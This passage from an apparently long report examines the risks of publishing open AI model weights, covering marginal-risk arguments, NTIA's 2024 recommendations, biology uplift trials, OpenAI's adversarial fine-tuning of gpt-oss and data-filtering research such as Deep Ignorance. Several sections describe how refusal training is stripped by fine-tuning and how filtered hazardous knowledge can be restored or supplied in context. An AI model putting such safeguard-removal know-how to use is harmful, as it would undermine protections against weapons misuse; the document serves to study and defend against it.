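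Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Before open image generators existed, people made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 by 2020. But open models let users fine-tune a generator on one particular person, and once somebody has shared the altered model, others need no special skill to use it. Many image generators run on a phone or a laptop, which makes it infeasible to stop their spread. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more promising to act against models tailored to this purpose and the sites where people post the images.

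The procedure's designers listed its gaps. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it includes no method for weighing the risks of a release against its benefits or the downsides of not releasing.

### What openness adds

According to Kapoor and colleagues, the benefits and risks of open models both arise because anyone can obtain the weights, change them, and run them without the developer's involvement.

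One benefit of open weights is that anyone who has them can change which requests the model will answer. The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone, and the decision matters more as people come to rely on such models for information. A newspaper that investigates extremists might want a model that discusses their propaganda, while a school might want stricter limits than the developer chose. Hosted access is a poor substitute because the developer can always change the terms.

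Open weights also benefit researchers. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights. A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes published experiments impossible to repeat. Safeguards can also prevent legitimate research. In 2022, a group that wanted to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse one another, used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the abuse.

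Small companies also save the cost of training, which for the Llama 2 models would have been about $6 million at cloud prices in early 2024. Open models may also make the economy less dependent on a few systems. Kapoor and colleagues compare this dependence with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put computers around the world at risk because so many contained processors from the same few designers. If thousands of products use one AI model, they may all fail in the same way at once, but companies that can customise their models are less exposed to this risk.

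Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's safety claims and let people use AI without a reliable internet connection. They also count the spread of influence beyond a few rich countries and laboratories as a benefit in its own right.

Several of these benefits require more than access to the weights. Researchers cannot trace a model's bias to its training data if the developer keeps the data private. Developers of open models also see little of how people use them, so they lack the feedback that helps closed developers improve their products. And a company that downloads a free model still has to buy or rent chips from an industry dominated by a few firms. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the economic benefits are largely undocumented.

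Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but doubt that this will remain true of the most capable models. They argue that developers can provide many of the same benefits with less risk by giving vetted researchers and auditors deeper access, releasing a model in stages, or letting the public take part in decisions about it. They admit that these alternatives have shortcomings. The alternatives work best for auditing and research, and do much less for someone who objects to the developer deciding who gets access.

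### The NTIA report

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that July.

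NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions, which correspond to the three baselines. The risk had to be greater from open models than from closed ones. It also had to be greater from large models than from smaller ones and from other technology, such as search engines. Finally, future open models had to add to the risk from weights already published. NTIA considered this last condition the most relevant to proposals for restricting weights. In the fraud example, only the last $100,000 would count towards a restriction.

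NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. If a new model adds little risk because similar models are already available, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason.

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and actively promoting them, and it recommended monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. In its announcement of 30 July, NTIA (2024) presented the recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available, which sounds more enthusiastic than the report's conclusion.

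NTIA had several reasons not to restrict weights yet. A ban would cut researchers off from the models they needed to study, and might push investment and talent abroad. Developers in other countries could publish similar models anyway. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have held for software. But NTIA acknowledged that restrictions could make it harder for people to develop biological weapons and for rival states to build on American models.

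The executive order limited the inquiry to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA excluded those below 10 billion. This left out the image generators that people were already using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, although NTIA discussed that harm anyway. Size was also becoming a worse guide to ability. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

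### What would have changed the advice

NTIA wanted the government to choose warning signs for each risk in advance, set a threshold for each sign, and consider acting once a model crossed it. Restrictions would be appropriate if the marginal risks then substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The agency recommended testing closed models as an early warning, because open ones were likely to reach the same abilities within months or years. It called this lag the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during that period, before any open-weight model has the ability. If the lag is only 6 to 12 months, a government would have to test, decide and legislate within a year.

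An appendix gives an example of how such a decision might work. Officials would first establish how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to no special education, and then how hard the materials are to get. If only people with doctorates could do it, and only with materials from heavily regulated suppliers, the government would do nothing. If an average person could do it with the same materials, the only option listed is to restrict the models, closed as well as open. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that can be bought without legal obstacles, the government could restrict either the models or the materials.

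NTIA offered this as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. The example does not quite match the agency's own definition of marginal risk. Its threshold is whether a person could build a weapon with AI at all, and a model could cross it while being only slightly better than existing open-weight models. This approach may be sensible, because a government has reason to act when the chance of mass casualties is high enough, even if the latest release contributed only a small part of it.

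The advice also depended on the government monitoring these risks and responding to them, but NTIA acknowledged that the United States still lacked the capacity to do so effectively for many of them. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

Companies and other governments have since begun using this comparison. OpenAI gave "differential harm" more weight in assessing its gpt-oss models than it had for earlier releases, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The EU's Code of Practice lets developers compare a new model with reference models.

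### Biology experiments, 2023 to 2026

The marginal-risk test matters most for biological weapons because the possible harm is enormous. It is also hardest to apply there, because no one can ethically run the real experiment. Researchers have run substitute experiments, and the designs of these have improved.

The 2023 studies had no comparison group, so they did not show how far participants would have got with a search engine. In one, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and described how to obtain them. In another, participants tried to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus from two versions of Llama 2. The original usually refused, but a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals gave some participants nearly all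 the key information.

Two studies in 2024 added that comparison. The research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among those with doctorates and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information. They added that information may not be the main obstacle.

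A written plan can't test the manual skill needed to grow a virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore had 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The vendors' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were off.

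The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The participants received no protocol, so they had to find out what to do and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was whether they completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling the DNA, and producing the virus.

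Four of the 77 people with AI models managed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

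Other measures favoured the group with AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main measure because they chose it after seeing the results, but it uses much more of the data.

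The models helped most with step-by-step instructions. For the DNA task, they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the people with AI had become somewhat less confident in it, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is the best evidence so far on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, but its question was narrower than the one in the debate about open weights. Hong and colleagues compared AI with a no-AI baseline, the internet, and tested no open-weight model. Because the safety classifiers were off, the results suggest what a novice might get from an open-weight model of similar ability. They are less informative about a trained biologist, a group working together for a year, or the stronger models that have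 appeared since 2025. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide what they were doing, which made their task easier than it would be in reality.

### Small steps from a rising baseline

If developers always compare a new model with the open-weight models already available, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten releases in a row each add 5% to the expected harm from some kind of misuse. The total is then

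1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

or 63% more than at the start. A regulator who blocks only releases that add more than 10% would approve all ten. A regulator who measures from a fixed starting point and allows an increase of at most 25% would block the fifth, which brings the total to about 28%.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 worked in a similar way within one company, since each version looked like a small step from the previous one. Competition makes the problem worse. If two developers are about to publish equally capable models, and each treats the other's release as inevitable, both will find a marginal risk near zero and publish, even though neither model would be public if both held back.

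Defenders of the test can answer that it still correctly describes the effect of a single decision. Because the first nine models would stay in circulation, blocking only the tenth would avoid about 8 of the 63 percentage points and would lose all of that model's benefits. The harm also need not grow this way. If better defences cut the expected harm by 5% between one release and the next, the two effects roughly cancel (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.00). Ten similar models may also overlap so much that the later ones add almost no risk.

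These are good reasons for a single developer to use existing open-weight models as its baseline, but weaker ones for a government, which can set a limit for everyone before the series of releases begins. NTIA recognized part of the problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. But neither NTIA nor Kapoor and colleagues gave a rule for adding up the risk from many small releases.

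### Publishing under uncertainty

A developer estimates marginal risk at release, but the weights remain available long afterwards, when people may have better ways of using them. Seger and colleagues stress that fine-tuning can remove refusals and, with enough skill and computing power, also add dangerous abilities that the model lacked when its developer tested it.

Waiting to publish a model's weights can be justified even when publishing at once looks worthwhile. Suppose a model brings 30 units of benefit a year for five years, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will discover, during the first year, a method of fine-tuning that makes it dangerous. If the weights are public by then, the harm is 1,000 units. Publishing at once has an expected value of 150 − 100 = 50. If the developer instead waits a year and publishes only if nobody has found such a method, it loses one year of benefits,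 but the expected value is 0.9 × 120 = 108.

The advantage of waiting disappears if the developer learns nothing new during the year. Outsiders may need the weights to discover the method, or may discover it only later. The developer would then publish after a year with the risk unchanged, for an expected value of 120 − 100 = 20, and would have done better to publish at once. Waiting is therefore worth most when someone uses the time to attack the model as a well-funded misuser would. Seger and colleagues ask for such assessments, including of how people might modify the model after release. They say that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", but may become safe to publish as society's defences improve.

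Seger and colleagues disagree with Kapoor and colleagues about whether defenders will keep up. With ordinary software, publishing the code tends to help defenders, because many people can find a flaw and the fix is often simple. Seger and colleagues expect this to work less well for highly capable models, whose flaws take a long time to study and are often hard to fix. Kapoor and colleagues point to cases where AI has strengthened defences, such as language models that improved the coverage of a widely used fuzzer. Each position may be right about different kinds of misuse. A company can repair a software bug that a model has found, but there is no comparable repair for an intimate image that has spread online, or for a new pathogen.

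Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight developer should treat a lower level of dangerous ability as a warning, because it cannot step in later if its tests missed something.

### When evidence is missing

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the available research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. This does not mean that the risk is low. The biology experiments do not show that it is low either, since even the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

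For catastrophic harm, even a modest effect can matter. If the yearly chance that an amateur causes an epidemic that kills a million people were 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), and AI made this 1.4 times as likely, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 140 a year. No experiment with 153 participants could detect a change of that size in so rare an event. The ratio of 1.4 comes from single laboratory tasks, and nobody knows how it would carry over to a real attack, so the example shows only why a statistically insignificant result is not reassuring by itself.

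NTIA found the evidence inconclusive in both directions, so the outcome depended on who had to prove their case. Because US law allowed publication by default, developers could go on publishing. Critics can fairly object that the people who would bear the harm had no say in that default. But if developers instead had to prove that a model adds no risk, they could never publish anything, because tests cannot show that every possible use is safe. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that open developers could not comply with some rules, such as those making them responsible for how strangers use a model they cannot monitor.

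The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma remains for open models. Casper and colleagues, writing two years after Kapoor and colleagues, still say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

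Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This was a reasonable compromise for hosted models, since the companies could add filters and monitoring and relax them later if the risk proved smaller than feared. A developer who publishes weights after the same test result can rely only on safeguards that are hard to remove from the weights.

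## Testing and hardening weights before publication: gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model would become if someone trained it for harm, and can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training the larger one to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The same month, researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported on models they had trained from scratch without hazardous biology text.

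### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them on each token. Its compressed weights fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a small company or a university department can run it.

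Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often a model refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that this method is flawed because it tests only the version the developer releases, which a determined attacker will modify.

One of OpenAI's results shows how misleading it can be to test only the released version of a model. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it had been trained to refuse them, but people who download the weights can remove that training. Experts scored roughly 20%. After OpenAI trained the model further to comply and to know more biology, it scored higher than the experts.

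OpenAI's researchers brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Outsiders soon did something similar, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

For its worst-case test, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could give an existing model a lot of extra training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

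Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure budget of several million dollars could pay for about as much computing, so the assumption that it could not build its own model depends more on a lack of expertise than on a lack of money.

OpenAI's team then took the role of an attacker and modified gpt-oss with the in-house tools the company uses to train its reasoning models. They made one version that no longer refused requests, one trained further in biology and web browsing, and one trained further on hacking exercises. They kept the modified weights private and published only a general account of the training. They did not try to improve the model at AI research, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the relevant threshold and extra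 training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model reached the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at this level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had been treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology since July. To assess marginal risk, the company also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would make the best open-weight models noticeably more capable in biology.

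To judge the modified gpt-oss against the High level, OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had already placed below High. If the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it would presumably be below High too. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what someone could get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. To judge the effect on open-weight models, it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

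### Results in biology

The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
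| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The experts' scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% comes from taking the answer that most experts chose for each question, while 36.4% is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates who took the test individually. On the multiple-choice questions, all the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts.

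The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. OpenAI's researchers ran their experiments on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and the model card, which covers the released version, shows o3 ahead on the same test.

Overall, the modified model was good at answering written questions about biology but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had given it extra training in this skill using protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. The skill matters to a novice who has the instructions but cannot get them to work.

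SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer tasks, and judged it below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training that it did not give the other open-weight models, and it ran those models without a browser on its own tests. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes the comparison stricter on gpt-oss, whose worst case was probably closer to the other models' than the scores suggest.

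### Results in cybersecurity

Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's cybersecurity skills. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text, then tested it on a separate set at professional level. The score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed 3 percentage points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several steps. Every model scored 0% without help, although OpenAI expected a human professional to solve all five.

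Most of the improvement in biology had come from ending refusals and adding the browser, which OpenAI's researchers found helped little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and even after training with a browser, it did not open the browser in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. A later model without these weaknesses might gain more from the same training, so the cybersecurity result is poor evidence about other models.

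An attacker can also let a model try again and again. OpenAI estimated the effect of repetition with this formula:

success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. A lower α means the model tends to fail for the same reason each time, so repetition helps less. With an invented p of 5%, an attacker would need about 27 attempts for a 75% chance of success if α were 1, but about 730 if α were 0.5.

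The researchers fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on its own machines while searching published code for flaws. On somebody else's live network, so many failures would make the attacker much easier to notice.

### The outside review and the decision to publish

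OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. The draft contained results for o4-mini, a closed model, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss.

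OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It added training data on debugging protocols to bring the test closer to the worst case, and it introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose questions the models could not have seen online. It also fixed faults in ProtocolQA that had inflated models' scores, and reran all the models.

METR (2025) describes the review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but it said its conclusions had not changed.

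OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. The company also found that at least one existing open-weight model came close to the modified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed the release in July for additional safety testing. The company published the weights in August.

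### OpenAI set its own bar

OpenAI wrote the definition of High, ran the tests and made the decision. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement based on test results, possible threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

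The missing criteria matter because the result was fairly close. METR describes o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss with, as near the High threshold. By then, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Either choice is defensible, but the choice could affect whether a model counts as High, and outsiders had no published rule to check it against.

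In OpenAI's defence, it published the expert baselines, the comparisons and the rejected recommendations along with its conclusion, so readers can apply a stricter standard. It also had no common standard to adopt. Tse and colleagues write in 2026 that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. But this does not explain why OpenAI kept its own thresholds private. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds, or at least show them to outside reviewers before running the tests.

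### The comparison changed during the tests

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a changing baseline. The baseline changed during testing, which made the release look safer without any change to gpt-oss. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio generally found the modified gpt-oss to be stronger. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

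Comparing a release with competitors' models is a reasonable way to measure the risk it adds, but many small increases can still add up. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, as OpenAI did by testing against the High level. That level can stop a gradual rise only if it stays fixed, and outsiders cannot check this while OpenAI keeps the thresholds private.

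### Attackers may have better tools later

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will still be available when better methods exist. OpenAI's researchers list changes that might have produced a more dangerous model, including more varied training data, more elaborate software around the model, and further training on the hazardous documents that the company had filtered out. The model card therefore describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds.

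The best reply is that few attackers have tools as good as OpenAI's or staff as skilled at using them. OpenAI also tried several other ways of improving the model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. By the time ordinary attackers catch up, they will probably be able to download a stronger model and have little reason to choose gpt-oss. This is a reasonable defence of gpt-oss, which was no stronger than o3. The defence would be weaker for an open-weight model ahead of all others, because attackers would have nothing better to switch to.

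OpenAI's threat model also excluded a case that METR describes, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, and others then build on it. Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register trial plans in advance. He proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified skill, infrastructure and money in some detail but gave no time horizon, although attackers can work on published weights for years.

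Worst-case tests also become less conclusive as models improve. OpenAI could reach a fairly clear result because gpt-oss failed some of the tests. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 warning about its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next level of dangerous capability might soon be difficult or impossible.

### Keeping hazardous text out of training

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew. It filtered hazardous text out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without the cut and does about equally well on general tests. They removed the refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. This is not very surprising, because a model can still learn a fact that appears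 half as often.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to remove almost all hazardous text from the training data. Safeguards that developers add after training tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, and further training can bring it back, usually within a few hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after processing a small batch of text.) O'Brien and colleagues expected a model that had never learned the material to be much harder to misuse, because an attacker would have to teach it the material from scratch.

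Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words from a list of terms common in hazardous biology papers. Documents with fewer than two such terms stay in the training data. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain hazardous material. Documents above a set threshold are left out.

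A fast word search screens the documents first, so the slower second stage has to read only about one in twelve. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To be safe, they applied only the word search to the main training set and removed every document it flagged, 8.4% of the total. Training ended with a shorter phase on selected, higher-quality text. For this phase they compared a strong filter, which again removed everything the word search flagged (9.4%), with a weaker one that used both stages and removed 5%. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

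By the formula given earlier for training compute, each model took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Training models from scratch let O'Brien and colleagues isolate the effect of the data, but only in models far smaller than the leading ones.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related biology, to avoid asking for dangerous information itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model could therefore beat random guessing without knowing any biology. The researchers removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also created a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately,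 so it cannot compare them.

On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training, lowered those scores slightly more than filtering did. It scrambles the model's internal processing when a harmful topic comes up.

Filtering had little effect on ordinary ability. The researchers tested common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 53 subjects, and found no apparent loss outside biology. Any effect on high-school and college biology was minor. But they left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because the questions overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. The results therefore do not show how much virologists and vaccine developers, who are the most likely to notice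 the gap, would lose by using a filtered model.

### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

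When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

The 300 million tokens are a small amount, about 1/1,800 of the text the models originally trained on, and each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands, but they think good data would be harder to get. The public collection they used is fairly harmless, yet making it and its test questions cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

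That cost would stop a hobbyist but not the attacker OpenAI imagined, who could collect specialised data and had millions of dollars for computing alone. Filtering is still useful because it reduces the number of people who can misuse the model, mainly by protecting against the many with little money or expertise. But once one group has restored the knowledge and published the new weights, everybody else can download them.

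### Supplying the missing text

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. They could understand it without having learned its facts in training, and a filter cannot remove that ability without making the model useless. A web search tool could supply such text automatically.

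How much this matters depends on what is publicly available. If a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds less. The model may still help a novice understand a technical paper or combine several, which the test did not measure.

Filtering and circuit breaking work better together than separately. Circuit breaking helped where filtering failed, and models with both safeguards often could not answer even when the abstract contained the answer. But no safeguard in the study, alone or combined, held when the researchers both trained a model further and supplied it with text.

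For a closed model, the same weakness could be an advantage, because the developer could keep hazardous facts out of the weights and put them in a separate database that only vetted researchers may use. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what text users supply.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about hazardous biology, hoping this would work better than leaving a gap in the models' knowledge. It didn't, and the false texts often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models became more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

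Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. A model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to help with a pathogen, but it can be abusive without any special knowledge. If this hypothesis is right, filtering would do little against harassment or fraud.

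The study is also limited by its models, which handle only text, were not trained as chatbots, and are weaker than other open-weight models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also stress that their attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The results are good evidence that filtering can work, but they do not show that it would keep a leading model safe.

### Tamper resistance in 2026

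Developers would like tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that survive hostile training. OpenAI's researchers expected in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability, and that developers would then need ways to prevent people from training a model for certain tasks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge criticism that existing techniques either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to bypass, but consider it too early to abandon the techniques.

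Guidance from 2026 still assumes that safeguards in published weights can fail. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, describe open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues extend the problem to labels that identify text or images as AI-generated. A company that hosts a model can add these labels to all of the model's output, but users of an open-weight model can run it without labelling or remove any labelling built into the weights.

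To decide how much extra safety margin an open-weight model needs, Tse and colleagues would consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the model enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. In this approach, tamper resistance is one protection among several. A filtered model might need a smaller margin than an unfiltered one, but its developer would still have to test what a hostile user could add to it.

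### How common such tests are

Few developers test open-weight models in ways that fit the risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four evaluation approaches to address this and use them as criteria to assess 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

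These figures describe how developers evaluate their models, and a badly tested model can still be harmless. But without suitable tests, nobody has good grounds for calling a model harmless before release. Özcan and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published open-weight models of similar ability in the weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to rely on that judgment.

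The imbalance also weakens the incentive to test. Worst-case testing takes money and time, and may give a developer a reason not to publish. If a competitor skips the tests and publishes a similar model, the careful developer loses users while attackers get the capability anyway.

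## Kimi K3 and the value of holding a model back in 2026

Withholding a model with a dangerous ability keeps that ability from the public only until another developer releases it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that could break into computers, so that defenders could fix software first. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest known open-weight model when it came out in July, was still well behind the restricted models at hacking. A month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched one of the restricted models.

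### Who could use Mythos and Astra

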